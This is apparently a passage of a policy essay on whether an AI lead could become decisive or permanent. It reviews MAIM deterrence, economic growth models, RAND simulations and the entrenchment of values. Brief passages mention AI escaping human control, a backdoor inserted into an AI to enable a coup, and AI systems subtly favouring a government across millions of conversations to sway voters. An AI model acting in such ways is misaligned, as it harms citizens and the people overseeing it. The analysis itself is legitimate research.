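*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor would plausibly be willing to use it. A weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity might be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage therefore depends partly on who controls it. Bostrom's definition considers only ability, which is safer when judging a long-lasting institution, because a later leader may be willing to do what the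 present one would not.

### The time needed to build weapons, and leaks

AI might design a weapon in days, but somebody would still have to run experiments, build factories and fit the weapon into an existing army. Suppose a new system takes two years to build, and the leading project has the design six months before its rival. If both build at the same speed, the leader will have the only working system for just six months. While the leader is building, the rival has up to two years to steal the design, find a countermeasure or attack. Better robots would shorten the delay between design and deployment. Cyberweapons could largely avoid it, since they require little more than computers.

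In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects AI's military benefits to arrive gradually and unevenly. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, with some fields advancing much sooner than others. Discoveries will need checking and factories will need time to produce goods, so he expects no single moment to offer one country absolute dominance. If AI speeds up research very suddenly, Mazarr could be wrong about the small steps and still be right that factories will need time.

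Leaks could let rivals catch up with the leading project before anyone builds anything. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks a single AI project could keep secrets better than an entire economy could. However, a stolen AI would be more useful than a stolen blueprint. Soviet scientists had to turn what their spies learned into a working bomb, whereas a thief with enough computing power could run a stolen AI researcher immediately and use it to speed up research.

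### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

A country that feared falling behind could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival kept control of it. The state would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country a monopoly on power. It might start by secretly degrading an AI's training and escalate to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. They argue that the threat of sabotage would deter states from attempting such a project. The paper also proposes limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and working to stay competitive.

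Three RAND researchers criticise the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Mazarr's later summary, they argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, that no obvious threshold would show when to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

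Part of the proposal survives these objections. A saboteur could eliminate a six-month lead by secretly ruining six months of the leader's work, without destroying every data centre. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that frontier AI development is currently quite vulnerable to cyberattacks and physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also believe that states are already approaching such a standoff, in which case the practical choice is whether to make the threats clear or leave states to guess at them. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

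Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that expects one may attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. It considers ways for the leading state to reassure others, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications of its AI models. Rivals would need a way to check that the models followed those specifications.

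Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make such misjudgements more or less likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors are already neglecting safety and security to keep up.

RAND researchers have also proposed strategies that rely on surviving an attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI and protects its infrastructure by hiding, dispersing and strengthening it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and the ability to counter new AI-enabled weapons over winning the race. These measures could make war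 less likely, but outsiders would find it harder to stop a would-be dictator whose AI project was hidden and well defended. MAIM might prevent one country from dominating the world while still leaving every government free to fix values at home.

### What experts expect

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three groups, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Its authors work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

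- **Dominance:** the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences cheaply.
- **Extinction:** people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity.
- **Replacement:** AI will take over many human tasks without letting one actor prevail over all others.

Who controls the AI matters most under the dominance view. Under the extinction view, the AI will not obey whoever built it, and under the replacement view, other countries can still resist. Experts don't always fit one group. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in its discussion of all three views.

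Supporters of the dominance view expect AI that improves itself to turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Kokotajlo's car analogy shows a gap in this reasoning. The leader's capability advantage may keep growing while its lead in time stays the same, so a rival six months behind will still reach every dangerous capability six months later. To dominate permanently, the leader has to use its advantage to stop the rival during those six months, and it then faces the same problems of retaliation, construction and political will. The paper also notes that a winning state might not keep control, because an engineer who had inserted a hidden backdoor into the AI could seize power in a "snap coup".

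### How large current leads are

According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect the other to dominate suddenly. US officials and AI leaders assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. These experts accept that openly available models are less powerful, but expect them to give China a long-term advantage in global influence.

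Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could erase an American lead by building more infrastructure and stealing American methods. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. The possibility that China could catch up is a serious worry if, as he believes, even a short lead could be decisive, and it is part of his case that democracies must win the race.

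The size of one company's lead over others also matters, but comparing their released products can be misleading. A company may keep its best AI for its own research, so two companies with similar products could be progressing at very different speeds. If a company has much better AI than its competitors but no army, the government of the country where it operates could seize that advantage. A state that already has nuclear weapons, intelligence agencies and a large arms industry could turn the same technical lead into military power much sooner than the company could.

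A leader may also be able to constrain its rivals without dominating them militarily. RAND describes a disagreement over whether competitors would erode an early lead in AGI through investment and imitation or the leader could make its economic advantage permanent.

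## Whether an economic lead could become permanent

A country might also come to dominate without threatening anyone, by growing until everyone else's output was negligible compared with its own. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

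### Growth that keeps speeding up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects AGI to change this. A rich country today can build more factories, but it can't manufacture people to run them. With AGI and capable robots, extra output would pay for extra workers, who would produce still more output. The growth rate itself would then keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

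Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. An economy that follows the equation grows each year at a rate of k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. If k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, they develop like this:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
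|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader's share of their combined output rises from 67 percent to 98 percent. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can apply only until shortages of energy or materials slow growth.

The follower reaches size 2 in year 50, 50 years after the leader was that size. As in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, the lead in time stays the same while the gap in size grows. Growth would have to become much faster for a small lead to produce a very large gap. An economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival, when both grow at 3 percent a year, is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

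Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In an earlier RAND model, AI agents add only 3.8 percentage points to growth. At nearly 7 percent growth a year, an economy doubles in about ten years, and a 14-year lead would make the leader only about two and a half times as large as its rival. The argument that a lead could become permanent therefore depends on much faster growth than anything in that model.

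### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation treats each country as growing entirely from its own resources, but countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew alone, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

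He thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the total. This comparison is generous, because Britain started at about 1 percent of world output in 1500 and reached only 8 percent in 1900. The United States and its allies together wouldn't need such a rise, because they already produce slightly more than half.

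A country that stopped trading would also lose foreign suppliers. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the world economy would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in less than two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

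Davidson's reply works best if the break hurts both sides equally. A leader that relied on a few foreign companies for chips might lose much more than those companies' home countries did, and its share could fall below half just when it needed a majority.

### Copying by followers

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier for competitors to reproduce.

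A large leading economy can survive a costly break in trade, but to stop its technology from spreading abroad, it has to prevent a huge number of deals that both parties want. Suppose American companies have the best AI. To get the most value from it, they need workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might teach workers at a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German manufacturer may keep most of the profit.

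Each such sale makes the American seller richer but shrinks the United States' share of the future world economy. The seller has no reason to care about the national share, so the government would have to forbid the sale to protect it. A ban would cost American companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. American policy has partly gone the other way. In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* described a strategy of establishing global dominance through technology exports. Exports can make customers dependent on the supplier, but they also give those customers products to study.

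How much diffusion matters depends on its speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of competition between two countries, the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by copying. If both countries do research at a steady pace, the gap settles at this size:

gap = (leader's monthly progress − follower's own monthly progress) / fraction closed each month

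Suppose the leader advances 10 units a month, the follower's own research adds 4, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 60 units. If research becomes ten times as fast in both countries but copying doesn't speed up, the gap settles at 600. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 60.

Kokotajlo thinks leaks depend on people and so speed up much less than research does, which would give the leader an advantage. Human engineers who took apart an imported robot would work at their old pace, and the leader might replace the design before they understood it. But a country that could buy or build nearly the best AI could use that AI to reverse engineer the robot. A leader that wanted to stay ahead might therefore gain more by withholding its best models than by banning exports of the robots and other products they design.

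### The danger of setting a precedent

If a majority can outgrow a minority once, a majority within the winning group can do the same to the rest of that group. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 form a smaller bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc, for fear of ending up in a later minority.

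Davidson thinks the fear might not stop them. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as liberal democracy could hold a bloc together, since no smaller group within it would have as strong a reason to exclude the rest. A single country also has a government that can keep part of its economy from breaking away.

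These replies suggest that different controllers have different weaknesses. A state can suppress a split by law, whereas a coalition has to rely on trust or commitments its members can't escape. If the coalition builds those commitments into its AI systems, it becomes more stable because part of its founding agreement is then very hard to revise.

### Claiming resources in space

A leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop making discoveries, and its rivals could then catch up. Davidson argues that resources in space could make its lead permanent before then. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials.

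Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead, and it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources. When others later match its technology, it will still have nine times as many resources as all of them combined. Claiming space in proportion to output would preserve an existing imbalance without increasing it. For a country with 60 percent of output to end up with more than 90 percent of the resources, early arrivals would need some advantage over later ones. Davidson considers such an advantage plausible but leaves the question open. Rivals might also foresee the outcome and try to prevent it.

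In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss several possible advantages of reaching space early. Good orbital positions are scarce, and a country that starts first has more chances to improve its machines. Building equipment in space also avoids the cost of launching it from Earth. They also discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or by striking launch sites.

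SpaceX, a private company, currently provides most of this capacity. It launches nearly 80 percent of all payload sent into space and carries out 94 percent of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). A government that wanted to claim the solar system would need SpaceX's cooperation or control over the company.

This route to dominance could lock in values without conquest. A country with most of the solar system's resources might be unable to impose its values on a nuclear-armed neighbour, which could keep its own way of life with a tiny share of the resources. But nearly everything anyone built would still reflect the dominant country's values.

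### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), uses simulations to study when a temporary lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes a capacity to dominate, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader would want to use that capacity or could turn it into political control.

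The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how capable each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each economy uses AI.
- **Hardware:** how much computing equipment, data-centre space and energy each side has for running it.
- **Capital:** how many other productive assets each side has, which becomes a separate gap when investment adjusts slowly.

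Better AI gets wider use, and the experience gained from using it improves the AI further. The extra income also pays for more hardware. Copying works in the opposite direction, as does market saturation. When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the lead grows if:

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are 0.2 a year. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly.

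Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits the use of AI and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead grows if the feedback between technology and deployment is strong enough | Scarcity holds the leader back unless its income pays for new hardware quickly enough |
| **Slow investment** | The same feedback determines whether the lead grows, but the income gap opens later | The lead can build up gradually as income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce one another |

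Slow investment therefore gives the follower more time, but it can't stabilise a lead that the other feedback is already widening.

### How often the simulations end in dominance

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and Sytsma drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges. Sytsma labels a run "DEA-100" if a decisive economic advantage makes the leader's income 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If both start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

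About 51 percent of the runs ended in DEA-100. In another 21 percent, the economies were on course to converge. The remaining 28 percent had a self-reinforcing lead that was still modest after 20 years, when the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher. Longer head starts made extreme dominance more common:

| Head start | DEA-100 with fast investment | DEA-100 with slow investment |
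|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, which in this model means a technology gap that widens by itself. In 80 of the others, the main driver was the leader's reinvestment of income in hardware, and in the remaining two it was the feedback between deployment and technology. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the others usually took longer.

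The overall 51 percent figure depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The yearly rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. About 62 percent of runs should therefore have had one from the outset. On that basis, DEA-100 occurred in roughly 78 percent of runs with an intelligence explosion and only about 5 percent of those without. For a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the 5 percent figure is much more relevant than the 51 percent average.

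Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower responded once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules to discourage other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows the share of DEA-100 outcomes that each policy prevented:

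| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The percentages for cases without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helped, as strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap prevented about a quarter of the DEA-100 outcomes that involved an intelligence explosion. All these figures depend on the follower being able to carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may have little power to cut off the leader's supplies unless it controls something the leader can't replace.

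The model rests on strong assumptions. Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits output. An appendix relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing could change. While people still do much of the work, additional AI raises output by less. The model also assumes that AI is aligned, and it leaves out new alliances and most trade between the two economies. In the model, the follower's rate of copying doesn't rise as the gap widens, although a larger gap would give it more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier at larger gaps, the lead could become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

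Each run has a fixed rate of diffusion, so the simulations can show how slow copying would have to be for a lead to last, but not whether a government would manage to slow it that much.

### Which controllers could block diffusion

Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Competing companies would struggle to make that effort because each profits from sales that help other countries catch up. The US government could overrule them, but it would also have to exclude other democracies from trade, which many Americans would oppose.

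A tightly run state would face less resistance to blocking trade that would help others catch up. Davidson gives the example of a small group that has seized a government and uses obedient AI to run the economy, so it can block such trade. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. If so, a democratic lead in AI models would give only partial protection.

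Davidson considers a bloc of the United States and its allies the most likely to succeed. They already restrict exports of AI chips and could extend those controls to AGI. Such a bloc might leave authoritarian countries permanently behind while regarding every step as defensive. Its members would have to enforce the controls together, since one government that allowed its companies to sell freely could undo much of the effect.

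A single company could coordinate better than a country full of competing ones. Davidson considers it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning factories, machines and other productive assets. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson originally estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, so the process would take nearly nine years. He later revised his view in the company's favour, reasoning that it could start expanding with the much more capable AI that exists at the end of an intelligence explosion. The company would still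 have to keep its government from intervening throughout, even though the government could see its growing industrial base as a military threat.

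## Whether those in control would choose to fix values

A controller that could make its values permanent might choose not to. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they couldn't change if they later changed their minds. MacAskill thinks some of those in power would probably try, because rulers have often tried before. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed it.

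These rulers wanted to destroy competing beliefs, which isn't quite the same as wanting to make their own permanent, and none of them had that option. Historians also write less about rulers who tolerated dissent, so the examples are better evidence that some controllers would entrench their values than that most would.

### Motives for entrenchment

Self-interest is the simplest motive. Leaders today gain little personally from a regime that outlives them. That would change if an intelligence explosion produced technology for indefinite lifespans, because leaders could then enjoy power for as long as they kept it. MacAskill adds that superintelligent advisers could tell them exactly how to keep it. Still, self-interest is more a reason to hold on to power than to fix values, since selfish rulers may prefer to remain free to change their goals later.

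Selfish and idealistic controllers both fear rivals, because power helps them protect whatever they value and other people want it too. An intelligence explosion would also bring new threats, such as widely available bioweapons and highly persuasive ideologies. Mass surveillance could reduce some of these threats, so a controller might introduce it for public safety and become much harder to remove as a result.

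Ideology can also push well-meaning people to lock in their values. A committed democrat who leaves the future open accepts some risk that fascists will one day take over, just as a committed fascist accepts some risk of communism or liberal democracy. MacAskill suggests that either of them might see declining to lock in their values as "morally reckless".

This reasoning is persuasive only to people who are fairly sure they are right. Suppose a leader sees a 10 percent chance that a terrible ideology will win if values stay open, and a 20 percent chance that her own values contain an equally terrible error that later generations would otherwise correct. Locking in her values would remove the first risk but make any such error permanent. A leader with such doubts has a better case for protecting a few safeguards, such as free criticism, than for protecting everything she believes. But leaders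 who have just won a race to build advanced AI may have few doubts.

Values might also settle without any of these motives. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen by default if people had made every major invention, no longer died of old age, and could easily give AI systems any goal, and if no goal made an AI better at competing. Nothing would then push values in a new direction. The controller's intentions would matter less than the values people happened to hold when change stopped.

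### The case for accountable controllers

An elected prime minister can fear fascism as sincerely as a dictator fears elections, so the argument for accountability depends more on the consequences leaders face for acting on such fears than on their motives.

Moral progress often depends on people having to justify their views to others who disagree. A dictator feels no such pressure and, as MacAskill points out, never has to encounter an opposing view. Parliaments, courts and newspapers force an accountable leader to hear objections, including the objection that a plan would bind people who haven't yet been born.

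Elections can also remove a leader before entrenchment is complete. A leader who needs ten years in power to secure another twenty may be voted out after four or five. However, a government that expects to lose the next election has a reason to bind its successors while it still can. Elections therefore limit a leader's ability to entrench values more reliably than they reduce the desire to do so.

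The remaining part of the argument is that groups with different moral views could trade, as Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a much better version of ordinary human life, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could shape the Milky Way as it liked and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Similarly, if most people cared little about the welfare of AI systems but could improve it cheaply, a minority that did care could pay them to do so.

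Trade of this kind needs several parties with something to offer, and a dictator doesn't need to bargain with anyone. If a few people hold all the power, fewer moral views are represented among them, and the best view is more likely to be missing.

Majority rule doesn't guarantee compromise either. A majority can ban something it merely dislikes but a minority values enormously, and people may vote to show loyalty to their group. Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. The argument from compromise therefore supports protecting minorities and preventing threats, which elections alone don't do.

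Like an AI-enforced treaty, a compromise could itself become permanent, although it would lock in a wider range of values than a dictator would.

### Evidence on the personalities of dictators

MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely to have "dark tetrad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). He thinks such a dictator would be more likely than an average person with the same power to do something extremely bad, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

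Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, provide some relevant data. They used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They identified 14 of the candidates as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4:

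| Trait | 14 "autocrats" | All 143 others | 59 others on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The 14 scored higher on all three traits, but the gaps shrink when they are compared with other right-wing politicians. For Machiavellianism, the smaller gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

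These figures deserve limited weight. An average of about six experts rated each candidate, using only two statements per trait, and the experts leaned slightly left. Nai and Toros chose the 14 because observers already described them as autocrats. A scholar who knew that Duterte had defended extrajudicial killings would probably rate him as callous for that reason, so the ratings may partly reflect the behaviour that put him on the list. The study also didn't measure sadism, the trait most relevant to MacAskill's example of torture.

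More importantly, all 14 had won office through elections rather than seizing power, and the data leave out countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea. The results therefore count against the hope that elections will keep such people out. Emmanuel Macron, who was not on the list of autocrats, also scored above 3.5 for narcissism.

Other research has similar weaknesses. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies, published since 2002, of such traits in politicians. Four-fifths relied at least partly on ratings by outsiders, and politicians took part directly in only 17.5 percent. Half focused on the United States. The traits had both good and bad associations, depending on the setting. Smith and colleagues stress how hard it is to show that a trait caused a leader's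 behaviour.

It remains plausible that ruthless people seek power more often and win it more often where there are few rules. Even so, they might be a minority of dictators. If 1 percent of people are dangerously ruthless, and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to become dictators, about 9 percent of dictators would be dangerously ruthless. That is a serious risk if one person rules the world. But every dictator, ruthless or not, would have nobody to tell them they were wrong, and this argument doesn't depend on disputed personality ratings.

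### How majorities entrench values

Democracies already fix some values deliberately. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949, forbids amendments affecting certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal system, however large the majority in favour. Its drafters had seen the Weimar Republic give way to Hitler, and they reasoned much as MacAskill's worried democrat would.

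Most people would welcome this rule, which mainly protects Germans' ability to change their minds about everything else. But elected politicians don't always choose so well. Two-thirds of each house of the US Congress voted for the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery. They did so even though they were accountable to the voters of the time, who did not include enslaved people.

Majorities could also entrench values without passing a law. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might choose to be permanently certain of one faith. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make themselves unable to accept views their community considers racist or communist. If most people did this and lived for a very long time, the majority's opinions could become permanent even if every election remained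 free.

Elections restrain a controller only if voters form their opinions independently of it. Suppose a government trains the AI systems that most citizens use for news, schooling and advice. If those systems slightly favoured the government in millions of conversations, it might win every election without forging any ballots. Voters could still remove the government but would rarely want to. In the extreme case MacAskill describes, a regime designs its population to support it and no longer needs to watch anyone. A body that controls both the most capable AI and the information voters receive is therefore less accountable than its constitution suggests.

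Some of those affected will have no vote under any political system. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, but this might still be wrong. People who don't yet exist can't object to decisions about whether they will exist.

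A controller answerable to every living adult could lock in a grave wrong against those without a vote, with the approval of nearly everyone who has one. Protecting the voteless would require voters to care about them, or rules that gave somebody the power to act on their behalf. This isn't an argument for dictatorship, since a dictator would be no more answerable to them.

### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

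According to one optimistic view, who controls advanced AI matters less than it seems, because careful reflection would lead very different controllers to similar values. If so, even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

The view has some support. Many moral disagreements are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. Extreme wealth might also make people more generous, because once they have every personal luxury, there may be little left to do with the rest of their wealth except help others. Finally, altruists may save more than people who care mainly about their own present comfort,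 so their share of the world's resources could grow over time.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that these forces are strong enough. People with different moral views currently agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. With far more advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate goals directly, and those goals differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people reflecting on morality to walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

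Good advice also might not change what a controller does. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and they ask them how to achieve their aims but rarely whether those aims are mistaken. People may not want to follow their own better judgement either. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers.

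The evidence on wealth is also discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5 percent return would give them $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they donate only about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Some desires also have no limit. A ruler might collect galaxies for their own sake or want more monuments than a rival has. Patient altruists might eventually control most resources, but an early lock-in would leave them no time to do so.

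Moral convergence is doubtful whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so strange that people who learn them refuse to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different intuitions have no obvious reason to end up agreeing on every important detail. For example, two utilitarians might agree to maximise happiness but disagree about which experiences are happiest.

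The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related doubt in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some AI researchers worry that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future if it pursued them with enormous power. Carlsmith asks why the same worry shouldn't apply to people. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians think in very similar ways, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty so that nobody could suffer. He calls the claim that most people would agree after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

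Carlsmith expects that many people, given such power, would do much better than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. He doesn't conclude that everyone else's values are worthless. Taken to its limit, that reasoning would lead each person to trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change them. He mainly suggests considering the balance of power as well as values. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has unchecked power over everyone else. Present arrangements involve "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what one's neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators.

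Carlsmith adds that dividing power isn't enough, because a world shared among many bad controllers would still be bad. People with good values also need enough power to protect themselves. In another essay in the series, he points out that human values include tolerance and respect for those who see things differently. A controller that held those values strongly might use its power to leave room for others, although it would still have to decide how much intolerance to allow.

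Moorhouse and MacAskill think their arguments make it less plausible that human beings would converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens, in which case any human controller would do. What people have in common seems too vague to lead them all to the same precise moral view. If something stronger did, such as very good arguments for that view, it would probably persuade many AI systems and aliens too. That leaves broad convergence or almost none. If convergence is broad, what matters most about a controller is whether it would reflect honestly and act on its conclusions, and a controller that must answer critics seems more likely to do both. If there is almost no convergence, a single controller's values would exclude nearly everyone else's, and most moral views could survive only if power were shared.

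### How long past regimes have lasted

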